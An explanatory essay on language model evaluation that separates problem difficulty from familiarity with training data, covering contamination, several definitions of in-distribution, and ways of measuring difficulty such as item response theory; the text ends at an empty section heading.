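# Telling hard but familiar problems from novel ones when evaluating language models

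## Why a high score on a hard test is ambiguous

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of examples to write text. Researchers test it by setting it problems and counting the correct answers. A high score on hard problems has two possible explanations. The model may have a skill that would carry over to other hard problems, or its training examples may have included so many similar problems that answering these took little skill. The score would be the same in either case, but the two explanations lead to different predictions about how well the model will do on kinds of work it hasn't been tested on.

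### How a language model learns

During pretraining, one of several stages of training, a language model receives text such as web pages, academic texts and computer code, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to lower the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A worked solution that a thousand authors have written out in their own words enters that average about a thousand times, while one that nobody has written down never enters it. This is the basic reason a model solves common problems more easily than rare ones of the same difficulty.

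Pretraining uses by far the most text. DeepSeek-AI, a Chinese developer, reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it pretrained one model on 32 trillion tokens and a larger one on 33 trillion. In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue training on a smaller set of chosen examples, often questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempts, and the algorithm makes the successful ones more likely. DeepSeek used both methods to train separate expert models for fields such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to imitate them, which is called distillation. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, models have improved increasingly through these later stages and through extra computation when they are used.

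A problem can therefore become familiar to a model at any stage of training, and searching only the pretraining text could miss it. The training distribution is the mix of text and tasks from which developers drew the training examples for all stages. A problem is in-distribution if it is likely to come from that mix and out-of-distribution if it is unlikely to. Both terms depend on a stated definition of what makes two problems alike.

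### Why statisticians keep the test apart

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a rule for scoring the answers. MMLU, for example, consists of 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions. The method behind such tests is older than language models. As *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard* (2025) describes it, a researcher trains a model from scratch on one portion of the data and evaluates it on a test set that it was not trained on. Without that separation, the score could be worthless, because a program that merely stored its training problems and their answers would get full marks on those problems and fail on all others.

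Suppose an evaluator draws n test items at random from a population of problems, D, independently of the training data. If the model would answer a share p of the problems in D correctly, its test score will equal p on average, with a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n). For 1,000 items and a p of 0.8, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points. The score is a sound estimate of p only if the items really come from D and nobody used them to build the model.

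The score also estimates accuracy only on problems drawn from D. A score of 80% on sums in base ten estimates the model's accuracy on other base-ten sums drawn the same way. A longer test would make that estimate more precise but still wouldn't measure accuracy on sums in base nine.

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, recalls in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that long before chatbots, researchers put test sets on the internet for everyone to use, although according to statistical theory they should have kept them locked away. In image recognition, this did surprisingly little harm to comparisons between models. Models ranked in largely the same order on different datasets, but their accuracies did not carry over, even between similar datasets. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to know how well a model will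 do on different material, and not just which of two models is better.

### Difficulty and familiarity are separate scales

Difficulty is how much skill or work a problem demands, regardless of what the model trained on. Familiarity is how closely the problem resembles the model's training data, and novelty is the opposite. People tend to confuse difficulty with novelty because human students usually meet hard material later and less often than easy material, but a language model's training doesn't follow that pattern.

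The Gaussian integral is a hard problem that is also very familiar. The task is to find the area under the curve e^(−x²) from minus infinity to infinity. The usual method, finding a function whose derivative is e^(−x²), fails, because no combination of the standard functions will do. The way out is a trick. Call the area I and multiply it by itself, so that I² becomes the volume under the surface e^(−(x²+y²)). Then describe the plane by distance r and angle instead of x and y. The change of coordinates brings in an extra factor of r, and r·e^(−r²) is easy to integrate:

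I² = 2π ∫₀^∞ r·e^(−r²) dr = 2π · ½ = π, so I = √π.

A derivation can be hard because it depends on a trick that a good student who had never seen it could spend days looking for. But if many textbooks contain the trick, a model that reproduces the derivation may only have memorized it.

Adding 27 and 62 in base nine is an easy but unfamiliar problem. Base nine uses only the digits 0 to 8, so a column carries when it reaches nine instead of ten. Seven plus two is nine, which gives 0 and carries 1. Two plus six plus the carried 1 is nine again, so the answer is 100. A child who can carry could do this after a minute's explanation, yet hardly anyone writes down sums in base nine. A model that falls back on base ten gives 89, which is easy to recognize as a mistake because base nine has no digit 9. An answer of 90 would suggest that the model carried correctly in the first column but failed to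 carry in the second.

| | Familiar | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | The Gaussian integral | An unsolved problem that needs an idea unlike any in print |
| Easy | 27 + 62 in base ten | 27 + 62 in base nine |

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) used arithmetic in different bases, among other tasks, to separate difficulty from familiarity. It tested GPT-4 and three other models on adding two-digit numbers in bases 8, 9, 10, 11 and 16. The models did much worse outside base 10, in some cases falling from near-perfect accuracy to near zero. Among the other bases, they did better in 8 and 16 than in 9 and 11, even though 9 and 11 are closer to 10. Accuracy followed how common each base is in text, where 8 and 16 appear far more often because programmers use them.

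These models date from 2023, so their scores don't show how well current models would do. The experiment also shows how hard it is to vary familiarity alone. Wu and colleagues concede that base eleven could be considered harder than base ten because it has an extra digit, or base nine harder because its sums are longer on average. These differences look too small to explain the large drop in accuracy, but they would matter if the drop were smaller.

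### Two opposite errors

An evaluator who looks only at difficulty will misjudge how much a result proves in two of the table's cells, easy-unfamiliar and hard-familiar. Results in the other two are easier to interpret. Everyone expects a capable model to add 27 and 62 in base ten, and a model that solves an unsolved problem with a new idea has plainly done something difficult.

One mistake is to infer general ability from success on hard but familiar items. Bayes' rule gives its size. A correct answer multiplies the odds that a model has a general skill by the ratio

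P(correct | skill) / P(correct | no skill).

Suppose a model skilled at integration gets the Gaussian integral right 99% of the time. An evaluator who considers only the problem's difficulty might assume that an unskilled model would succeed 5% of the time. A correct answer would then be about 20 times as likely from a skilled model as from an unskilled one, which is strong evidence of skill. But an unskilled model that can repeat the textbook derivation might succeed 95% of the time. The ratio then drops to 1.04, and a correct answer is almost no evidence of skill. (These percentages are invented to show the contrast.) A thousand such items would help less than one might expect, because recall could explain every correct answer.

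Long before there were computers, psychologists encountered the mistake of assuming that correct answers must come from the ability being tested. In an interview in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell uses Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do mathematics in the early 1900s, as a cautionary tale. Hans tapped out correct answers with a hoof, but he was responding to small, unintended movements by the people who asked the questions.

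The opposite mistake is to infer general inability from failure on easy but unfamiliar items, such as concluding that a model cannot do mathematics because it answered 89 to a base-nine sum. If base-nine sums were as easy for models as they are for people, a mathematically able model might fail one 1% of the time and an inept model 90% of the time, so the inept model would be 90 times as likely to fail. But suppose the able model slips back into base ten 30% of the time, because nearly every sum in its training used base ten. The inept model is then only three times as likely to fail. The failure still matters to anyone who needs base-nine arithmetic, but it is weak evidence about the model's ability with integrals, proofs or computer programs.

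The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls models' abilities "jagged" because the same models do very well on difficult benchmarks and fail at some basic tasks. It also describes an "evaluation gap", in which performance on tests before release often seems to overstate a system's practical usefulness. Both could arise because models are more familiar with some problems than others, but there are other possible explanations. Real work is messier than a test in many ways, and a model can fail a question just because it is badly worded.

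Models also don't necessarily do badly at tasks they had little training on. *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that builds benchmarks, treats the question as open but rejects the strongest version of the claim that they do. Models have improved at puzzles from a game that Epoch AI has not disclosed and that developers seem unlikely to have trained them on. On MirrorCode, which asks for large software packages written from scratch, models do nearly as well in rarely used programming languages as in common ones. These results are evidence against attributing every high score to recall.

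### Why language models make the problem acute

The older method worked because the researcher chose the training data. People evaluating a language model usually neither know nor control what it was trained on. Hardt compares the result to an exam in which a worse student may have crammed harder. He favours fine-tuning every model on the same task-specific data before comparing them, so that they all have the same preparation. This makes the ranking fairer, but it cannot show how a model handles novel problems, because it makes the test more familiar to all of them.

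The size of training corpora is one obstacle to checking whether a model has already seen a test problem. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, note that these corpora have grown by a factor of thousands since 2020. At roughly three-quarters of a word per token, a person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 180,000 years to read DeepSeek's 32 trillion tokens. Developers filter their data for contamination, meaning test items or their equivalents, but the filters mostly detect shared wording and can miss a reworded problem. Spiesberger and colleagues say that nobody has yet evaluated a language model with training and test data strictly separated and the separation verified on an open corpus.

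Outsiders can't inspect most training corpora. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) examined 30 language models and found that the developers of only 9 had published enough for others to judge the overlap between training and test data. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) graded 13 companies on 100 indicators. The mean score was 41, down 17 points in a year, and training data was among the weak areas. Companies that let anyone download their models may still keep the training data secret. DeepSeek and Alibaba both release their models' weights, but they scored 32 and 26.

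An evaluator could no longer determine what a model had trained on even with a complete copy of the public internet, because developers now generate much of the training text. For the models in the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the data company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion tokens of synthetic data, about 6.5 trillion of them by rephrasing web text. Rephrasing puts the same content into the training data in more wordings, so a problem that was rare on the web may not be rare in training.

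Some synthetic data imitates the benchmarks themselves. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes how NVIDIA generated new questions from the training portions, but not the test portions, of many public benchmarks, copying their structure, subject, difficulty and answer format. To test these questions, NVIDIA continued pretraining a related model for 100 billion tokens. Adding the questions raised the model's score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 30.8 to 41.9. Its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, rose only from 64.8 to 66.6, and its average mathematics score barely changed.

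None of this is against the rules, and the model may well have learned some science. But random guessing on GPQA's four-option questions gives 25%, so the model started not far above chance, and part of the gain could come from learning how to handle questions of that form. The much smaller rise on MMLU-Pro, which also tests academic knowledge, is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it. Eleven points is a large gain on a hard science test, but the score alone doesn't show what caused it.

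Reinforcement learning adds practice tasks, which outsiders see even less of. Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, describe these tasks based on interviews with 18 people at AI companies and the start-ups that supply them. A typical task consists of an instruction and an automatic grader. The instruction might be to fix a bug so that the software's tests pass, or to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing on a copy of a rental website. Most interviewees who gave a price put it between $200 and $2,000 per task. Some of the bug-fixing tasks closely resemble those in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming benchmark. Sales are largely private, and suppliers do not always know how a developer uses what they sell. An evaluator who writes a new programming test therefore cannot look up whether a developer has already bought many tasks like it.

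### The order of work

To classify a test item by difficulty and familiarity, an evaluator must first define "in-distribution." A base-nine sum is novel if only sums with the same digits in the same base count as similar, but familiar if any addition with carrying counts. The evaluator then needs a measure of difficulty that does not depend on models' scores. The next step is to determine what the model saw in training, by searching the corpus if it is open or inferring from indirect evidence if it is closed.

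If doubt remains, evaluators can use new tests that are progressively less familiar to the model. These can start with new problems of a known kind, then move to new combinations of familiar skills, rules that are new to the model, and finally open problems, some of which AI systems have since solved. Evaluators can use the results to ask how far a benchmark score supports a claim about ability, and whether interpolation (answering between known examples) differs in practice from real generalization when the examples total trillions of tokens.

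## Choosing a definition of "in-distribution"

An evaluator might call a test item in-distribution because it lies between the training examples, because it is a likely draw from the training distribution, because some training example teaches enough to solve it, or because the developer trained the model on that kind of task. The sum 27 + 62 in base nine is in-distribution under some of these definitions but not others.

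### Lying between the training examples

The geometric definition treats each example as a point in space. If a program learns to estimate house prices from floor area using houses of 50 to 200 square metres, pricing a house of 120 square metres is interpolation and pricing one of 300 is extrapolation. With several measurements per house, the convex hull replaces the range. The hull contains every weighted average of the training points, where the weights are non-negative and add up to one. For points on a sheet of paper, a rubber band stretched around them would trace the hull's edge.

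In one dimension, new points rarely fall outside the hull. If N training points and one new point are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, the new point is outside only if it is the smallest or largest of all N + 1. This happens with probability 2/(N + 1), or 0.2% for 1,000 training points.

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argued in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that this intuition fails when there are many dimensions. A point is outside the hull if it lies farther out than every training point in even one direction, and a 100-dimensional space has a great many directions. They concluded that interpolation almost never happens above about 100 dimensions.

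They cite a theorem by Bárány and Füredi about points drawn uniformly from a d-dimensional ball. In their version, a new point almost certainly falls inside the convex hull of the training points if there are more than 2^(d/2)/d of them, and almost certainly outside if there are fewer. For d = 100, the threshold is about 10¹³ points.

This misstates the theorem. Bárány and Füredi asked how many points one can draw before any of them falls inside the hull of the rest. That happens long before the hull fills the ball, much as two people in a group will share a birthday long before the group's birthdays cover every day of the year. *On the 1-convexity of random points in the d-dimensional spherical layer* (2018) gives a bound that, applied to a full ball, shows that with fewer than √(α·2^d) points, the probability that none lies in the hull of the others is above 1 − α.

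A new point is unlikely to land in the hull unless the number of training points, N, is exponential in the dimension, d. To see why, let y be any point in the hull, measured from the centre of the ball. Because y is a weighted average of training points x, the products x·y average to y·y under the same weights, so at least one training point has x·y ≥ y·y. That places y inside the smaller ball whose diameter runs from the centre to that training point. The smaller ball has at most half the radius of the large one, and so at most 1/2^d of its volume. The N smaller balls, one for each training point, together contain the whole hull, so a new point lands in the hull with probability at most N/2^d. For 10¹³ training points in 100 dimensions, this is less than 10⁻¹⁷.

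The correct thresholds are far higher. *Random Volumes in d-dimensional Polytopes* (Frieze, Pegden and Tkocz, 2020) reports that the hull needs roughly d^(d/2) points to fill a ball and about 2.14^d to fill a cube. For d = 100, that is 10¹⁰⁰ and 10³³ points. *Phase transition for the volume of high-dimensional random polytopes* (Bonnet, Kabluchko and Turchi, 2019) shows that the share of the ball covered by the hull of (d/(2x))^(d/2) points approaches e^(−x) as d grows. By that formula, covering half of a 100-dimensional ball takes about 10⁹³ points.

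So correcting the mistake strengthens the conclusion for points spread evenly through a ball or cube. But real data are not spread evenly, so the theorem does not apply to them directly, and the evidence for the conclusion there comes from experiments.

In simulations, Balestriero and colleagues found that the number of training points needed for their hull to contain new points depends on the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains the data. This number stayed the same as the surrounding space grew if the data lay in a four-dimensional flat subspace, but it grew exponentially if the data lay along a curve that bent through all the dimensions, even though a single number fixes each position on the curve. They also tested ImageNet photographs, using a trained network that turns each image into 512 numbers. With 10 of these numbers, chosen at random, 90% of test images lay in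 the hull of the training images. The share fell to 26% with 20 numbers and 1% with 30.

Image classifiers still do well on such test sets, so Balestriero and colleagues reject hull membership as a guide to performance. Hull membership also can't separate novel items from familiar ones, because it puts nearly every item in the same category.

In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) replied that the hull should be computed in a different space. Suppose two neurons respond to the angle of a line, each most strongly at a different angle. As the angle changes, the pair of responses traces a curve. An angle halfway between two training angles lies in their hull, but its pair of responses lies outside the hull of the two training pairs, because that hull is a straight line segment and the curve bends away from it.

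Bonnasse-Gahot trained small networks to recognize handwritten digits and everyday photographs. The 128 activities in each network's last hidden layer were then compressed with an autoencoder, a second network that reduces data to a few numbers and reconstructs the data from them. Eight numbers, and sometimes four, were enough to preserve the classification accuracy, and in that compressed space nearly all test items lay inside the hull. With 16 numbers, only about half did, which made it possible to compare hull membership with distance to the nearest training example as predictors of a correct answer. Distance predicted better, since the networks were prone to misclassify items far from any training example even inside the hull, but were likely to classify items just outside it correctly.

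The two papers disagree about whether networks interpolate, but both find that hull membership is a poor predictor of success. They disagree because they use different coordinates. Rotating or stretching a space doesn't change which points are inside a hull, but bending it can, so the answer depends on which representation the analyst chooses. Both papers studied image networks, and their findings may not apply to language models.

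The base-nine sum shows the problem. It can be written as (27, 62, 9), where the last number is the base. If the training data include the same digits in bases eight and ten, the sum lies exactly halfway between two training examples, so solving it counts as interpolation. The two answers as written, 111 in base eight and 89 in base ten, average to 100, which happens to be correct in base nine. The same method fails for 25 + 61, where the answers are 106 in base eight and 86 in base ten. These average to 96, but the correct answer in base nine is 86. Changing the base can abruptly change whether a digit carries, and an item's position in the hull doesn't show where this happens.

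### Leaving the subspace of the data

In *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2024) divides the region outside the convex hull into two parts. For two points on a sheet of paper, the convex hull is the line segment between them. If the weights can also be negative or greater than one, but still add up to one, the weighted sums cover the whole line through the points, which is their affine hull. Estimating a function on the segment is interpolation, and estimating it on the rest of the line is extrapolation. Ord's term for estimating it off the line is hyperpolation.

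If every training sum is in base ten, solving (27, 62, 9), meaning 27 + 62 in base nine, is hyperpolation, because the base never varies in the data. If the data also include sums in base sixteen, it becomes extrapolation, and if they include base eight as well, it becomes interpolation. If each base instead gets its own yes-or-no coordinate, the sum remains hyperpolation until the data contain an example in base nine.

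It may seem impossible to predict anything in a direction in which the data never vary. Ord answers with examples. In one, scientists measure a quantity along a line and find that it follows

f(x) = cos(√(x² + 400)).

The 400 looks arbitrary, but it is 20². If it is really the square of a second coordinate, y, which was −20 in every measurement, the formula becomes

f(x, y) = cos(√(x² + y²)),

the cosine of the distance from the origin. The odd curve is then a slice through circular ripples, like those around a stone dropped in a pool. The whole surface has a simpler formula than the slice, which is a reason to believe in it, and it predicts values at places where nobody has measured.

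Ord concedes that the problem is not well posed, because infinitely many surfaces contain any given curve. Interpolation has the same defect, since infinitely many curves pass through any given set of points. In both cases, a preference for simple functions narrows the choice.

A LessWrong commenter on Ord's paper objected that any set of points has reasonable interpolations, whereas the examples of hyperpolation all start from a slice of something simpler. Someone replied that copying the curve unchanged along the new direction always works, but admitted that it is boring. Ord comes close to accepting the objection, suggesting that slices of simpler wholes may be the only cases with a best answer other than such copying. This counts against hyperpolation as a general method more than it counts against the term as a name for a kind of novelty. However, measuring that novelty for a language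 model would require knowing what subspace its training data occupy.

Ord also discusses models that turn a photograph into a short film. The later frames are hyperpolation relative to the photograph, since a still image contains no variation in time, but they are probably mostly interpolation relative to the training data, which includes many films. An evaluator therefore has to specify whether an item is novel compared with the prompt or with the training data. In 2024, Ord took the apparent lack of new results in mathematics or science from AI models as a sign that they were poor at hyperpolation, but AI systems have since solved open problems, so this evidence no longer holds.

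### Being a likely draw

Statisticians usually define "in-distribution" by probability. In *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) compare the distribution of the training data, P_tr, with that of the test data, P_te. The ordinary theory of test sets applies if the two are equal, and otherwise there is a distribution shift. Because this compares whole distributions, classifying a single item x also requires a threshold τ, with x counted as in-distribution if P_tr(x) ≥ τ.

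In a small experiment, researchers can control almost exactly what is in-distribution. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) describes a model trained only on TinyStories, a collection of stories generated by GPT-4 that should contain no typos. The model processed text one character at a time, so a typo could not also change how the text split into tokens. The researchers then created out-of-distribution text by adding typos to a chosen percentage of words.

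Secret training data make it hard to define "in-distribution" for large models, and so does the way the models are tested. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines a benchmark as a distribution over prompts, formats, scoring rules and judges. Changing a question from multiple choice to free response can therefore shift the distribution even if the content stays the same.

A simple probability threshold would not work for text even if the evaluator had full access to the data. If every token has a probability of one half, a text of 10 tokens has a probability of about 1 in 1,000 and a text of 100 tokens about 1 in 10³⁰. The threshold would reject long texts however ordinary they were. Averaging over length helps, but a problem's probability can be split among thousands of wordings. To add up their probabilities, the evaluator must first decide which texts pose the same problem.

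A point can have high density and still be atypical. In a 100-dimensional normal distribution with a variance of 1 in each direction, the density is highest at the centre, yet nearly all draws lie about 10 units away from it. Any minimum-density threshold that accepts those draws would also accept a point at the centre.

Whether the base-nine sum counts as in-distribution depends on where the evaluator sets the threshold. Wu and colleagues define a task's default conditions as those that hold in most of its appearances in text, which for addition means base ten. Base nine is rare, but they call it "not a novel concept", and *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023) contains a worked solution of 75 + 48 in base nine, which later models may well have been trained on.

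Frequency and distance can also rank problems differently. Frequency mattered more in the addition test. But Wu and colleagues also asked for chord fingerings on guitars and ukuleles with altered tunings, and accuracy generally fell with distance from the standard tuning. The exception was drop-D, a popular alternative guitar tuning, on which GPT-4 did better than on any other altered tuning.

### Having an example that suffices

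Spiesberger and colleagues count a training item as a duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the training item is enough to solve the test item. One of their pairs consists of two Python programs that share little wording but both flatten a nested list, turning [1, [2, 3]] into [1, 2, 3]. The test solution works through a stack of unfinished lists, while the training example calls itself on each inner list.

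This functional relation goes in only one direction. Learning to add in every base is enough to add in base nine, but the reverse isn't true. The relation also differs from closeness in meaning. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the non-duplicate training texts closest in meaning to a benchmark's problems, and the model's score on the benchmark barely changed, although even the closest texts were not very close.

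The definition suits an evaluator who suspects that a model had already learned the solution to a hard problem. It also suggests training a model on the candidate example to see whether the model can then solve the test item.

The weak point is the word "suffices", because what suffices depends on the learner. A good student might need only one textbook chapter on number bases, while a model might need thousands of worked sums. A learner with unlimited deductive power could derive every provable theorem from the axioms, so no provable theorem would be novel. An evaluator must therefore limit how much reasoning the learner may add. In Spiesberger and colleagues' study, a pair of a training example and a test item counts if the training example states the same task, states a broader task that includes it, or supplies the insight the test item requires.

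### Having practised the kind of task

Wu and colleagues distinguish new inputs from new conditions. They describe a task as a function that turns an input into an answer under given conditions. For addition, the input is a pair of numbers, and the conditions include the base. A new pair in base ten tests whether a model can handle a new instance, while any pair in base nine tests whether it can handle a new version of the task.

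Under the task-level definition, an item is in-distribution if the developer trained the model on that kind of task, even if the item itself is new. An evaluator can sometimes apply this definition without seeing the training data. For example, NVIDIA disclosed that it imitated public benchmarks, which is enough to show that their format was familiar.

Tasks have no natural boundaries. "Addition", "addition in base nine" and "two-digit addition in base nine with two carries" are all kinds of task. *OODBench* (2026) describes a similar problem for models that process images along with text. Older tests relied on a closed list of categories and took their out-of-distribution items from outside it. Nobody can write such a list for models trained on open-world data.

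When a task has few possible instances, training on it can also lead to memorization. Base nine has only 72 two-digit numbers, so there are 72² = 5,184 ordered pairs to add. A developer could easily generate all of them as training data, leaving no new instances to test.

### Grades instead of a dividing line

Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) grades generalization by how much novelty a system can handle. A program that plays tic-tac-toe by working through every possibility shows no generalization, because nothing in the game is uncertain to it. A classifier trained on many pictures of cats and dogs shows local generalization if it can sort new ones, because the new pictures come from a known distribution. Broad generalization covers a wide category of tasks, including situations the system's makers could not have foreseen. A robot that can make coffee in a kitchen it has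 never entered would show this. Extreme generalization extends to entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones.

Chollet also distinguishes system-centric generalization, which means handling situations that are new to the system, from developer-aware generalization, which requires them to be new to the developer too. Suppose a developer notices that a model fails at base-nine sums and generates thousands of them for training. A sum left out of that set is new to the model, but the developer anticipated it. Chollet designed his puzzle test, ARC, with the aim of using tasks that are new to both. His grades of generalization are qualitative, however, and he gives no measurement for separating local from broad generalization.

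The table applies the definitions to 27 + 62 in base nine. The training data in the middle column are hypothetical.

| Definition | Training data | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Convex hull, base as a number | The same sum in bases eight and ten | Interpolation |
| Convex hull, base as a number | Sums in base ten only | Hyperpolation |
| Density of this exact sum | General web text | Probably out-of-distribution |
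| Density of addition in any base | General web text | In-distribution |
| Functional | A lesson on carrying in any base | In-distribution, if the model can learn from the lesson |
| Task-level, for "addition" | Sums in base ten only | In-distribution |
| Task-level, for "base-nine addition" | Sums in base ten only | Out-of-distribution |
| Chollet's grades | Many base-nine sums, but not this one | Local generalization |

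### Whether the distinction predicts anything

Given this spread of verdicts, one could object that any real task is partly inside the training distribution and partly outside it, so the dichotomy predicts little. Suppose a task has 50 independent features, each with a 95% chance of being familiar. The chance that all 50 are familiar is 0.95^50, or about 8%, so about 92% of such tasks would be novel in some respect. When a model failed on one of them, nobody could tell whether the novel part caused the failure.

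This is a good reason not to label a whole task as in-distribution or out-of-distribution. It is a much weaker objection to a comparison that changes one named feature, as Wu and colleagues did when they kept two-digit addition but changed the base. More generally, Yu and colleagues argue that researchers need to state the type and degree of distribution shift they have in mind, because no model can generalize to test data that bear no resemblance to its training data, and it is hard for one model to handle every reasonable shift at once.

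Wu and colleagues describe reasoning and reciting as a continuum. When they lengthened the sums from two digits to three and four, GPT-4's accuracy fell much more slowly in base ten than in the other bases, which suggests that the model had memorized part of base-ten addition. But accuracy in the other bases tended to be higher where base-ten accuracy was higher, which suggests some skill common to all the bases.

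A definition of familiarity is useful if it predicts accuracy among items of equal difficulty. In Bonnasse-Gahot's image networks, whether an item fell inside the convex hull of the training data did badly on this test, and distance from the training data did better. Frequency did well in Wu and colleagues' addition problems.

### Which definition for which question

An evaluator who wants to estimate a model's accuracy on more problems of the same sort should compare distributions and check that the new problems come from the same process as the test items. The task-level definition is more useful for comparing models whose developers may have prepared them differently, because practice on the format can change the ranking even if no test item has leaked. Chollet's developer-aware version applies to claims that a system can handle situations nobody planned for. Measuring how quickly accuracy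 falls as problems become less familiar requires a scale of familiarity, such as how often a condition occurs in text or how far an item lies from its nearest training example in a stated representation.

The functional definition is the best fit for deciding whether a hard problem was merely familiar, because it depends on whether the training data had already supplied the difficult step. It is also the best fit for judging a supposedly new idea. Hyperpolation describes what such an idea would be but gives no way to detect one. With the functional definition, an evaluator can at least search for an earlier example that would have sufficed.

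## Measuring difficulty separately from familiarity

An evaluator who rates a problem as hard or unfamiliar because a model failed it can't then use that rating to explain the failure. The evaluator needs a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the model's results. The main candidates are the length of the shortest solution, people's success rates and solving times, experts' ratings, and item response theory, a statistical method that rates problems and solvers together. Of these, only the length of the shortest solution is independent of what some group of solvers has practised, but it works for few kinds of problem.

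### The shortest solution

In the 15 puzzle, a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. A board's difficulty is the smallest number of moves needed to solve it, which is the same for every player. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, trained a small language model from scratch using only solutions to this puzzle. Each training example listed the 16 squares of a random starting board, then the moves a solving program made from there.

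After training on a million examples, the model solved 99.9% of new random boards. It could not have memorized them, because there are more than ten trillion possible boards. Yet it failed on a board one move away from the solution and on one that was already solved. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%.

Most random boards need at least 30 moves, and only about one in three million needs 20 or fewer, so a million random boards would probably include none that easy. The easiest boards were therefore the least familiar to the model. Measuring difficulty by this model's failures would have made a one-move puzzle seem harder than a 50-move puzzle.

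Few problems have such a clear list of permitted steps. The derivation of the Gaussian integral takes a few lines if changing to polar coordinates counts as one step, and many more if the solver has to justify the change. Counting steps also ignores how hard they are to find, which is what makes that derivation hard. A solver may also use more steps than necessary. Bhatia's model used 88 moves on one board, although no board requires more than 80.

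### Human performance and expert ratings

The share of people who solve a problem is easy to understand and applies to almost any task, but it depends on who is tested. SimpleBench, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning, has a human baseline of 83.7% from only nine participants. Solving times are useful when nearly everyone succeeds, because the success rates are then too close together to rank the problems. However, they include reading and typing time, and people who give up have no solving time, so averaging over only those who finish can make the hardest problems look easier than they are.

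Human results also depend on familiarity. Adding 27 and 45 takes two columns and one carry in both base ten, where the answer is 72, and base nine, where it is 73. Most adults would still be slower and make more mistakes in base nine, so a difficulty scale based on their results would rate that sum as harder, though the work is nearly the same.

Examination boards can reduce one form of this problem by field testing. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) describes how they put new questions into real exams without counting them towards the score, then analyse the answers. Students can't have studied those questions, although they may have practised many of the same kind.

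Expert ratings need no test takers, but they are subjective, and *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* cites evidence that they agree only weakly with difficulty estimated from students' answers. They don't predict models' results very well either. *RIDE* (2025) compared the answers of 35 language models to 2,000 mathematics questions with difficulty ratings from Art of Problem Solving, a community for competition mathematics. It measured agreement by Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two rankings match exactly, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. The correlation was −0.52 between the rated level and the models' average accuracy at that level, and 0.34 between the ratings and a difficulty scale fitted to the models' answers. This doesn't necessarily mean the experts were wrong, because people and models may find different things hard about a problem.

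### Item response theory

A raw success rate has the drawback that it depends on how able the solvers were. A question that 60% of professors answer correctly is probably harder than one that 60% of first-year students do. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for educational tests, corrects for this by estimating the solvers' abilities and the questions' difficulties at the same time. In its one-parameter version, also known as the Rasch model, the probability that solver j answers item i correctly is

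P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θⱼ − βᵢ))).

Here θⱼ (theta) is the solver's ability, βᵢ (beta) is the item's difficulty and e is about 2.718. P is 50% when ability equals difficulty, 73% when ability is one unit higher and 88% when it is two units higher. P depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. A computer estimates the abilities and difficulties that best explain a table of right and wrong answers.

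The two-parameter version adds a discrimination, αᵢ (alpha), for each item:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−αᵢ(θⱼ − βᵢ))).

Discrimination (α) is how sharply an item separates strong solvers from weak ones. A solver one unit above the item's difficulty has an 88% chance of answering correctly if α is 2, but only a 62% chance if α is 0.5. An ambiguously worded question might have a low α, because strong solvers get it wrong almost as often as weak ones.

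If every solver attempts every item, the one-parameter version ranks the items in the same order as counting wrong answers would. The method is more useful when different solvers have attempted different items, or when the items differ in discrimination.

*When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) points out that difficulty in this sense is relative to a population of solvers. That is a serious limitation when the solvers are language models. Suppose dᵢ is how hard an item would be for a solver with no special preparation, and fᵢ is how much the models' shared training data help with it. The logarithm of the odds of a correct answer is then

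θⱼ − dᵢ + fᵢ,

and the fitted difficulty is βᵢ = dᵢ − fᵢ. No number of extra answers from the same models can separate the two parts.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Gaussian integral has d = 3 and f = 4, and that a base-nine sum has d = −2 and f = −3 because base-ten habits interfere. Their fitted difficulties, d − f, are −1 and 1. A model with an ability of 0 would get the integral right 73% of the time and the sum 27% of the time, so the sum would rank as harder on the scale. Leaving the tested model out of the fit avoids circularity in the narrow sense, but it doesn't solve this problem, because the other models learned from much of the same web text.

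If one model has practised an item and the others haven't, the formula will fit badly, because that model will succeed where others of equal ability fail. A bad fit can therefore suggest unusual training. An evaluator can also compare a scale fitted to models with one fitted to people. If hᵢ is the help that people get from their own experience, the human difficulty is dᵢ − hᵢ. Subtracting this from the models' difficulty, dᵢ − fᵢ, cancels dᵢ and leaves hᵢ − fᵢ. An item that ranks as much harder on the models' scale than on the human one may therefore be familiar to people but not to models. This inference assumes that dᵢ is the same for both, which is false if, for example, the models can't see a picture clearly.

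### Training at one level and testing at others

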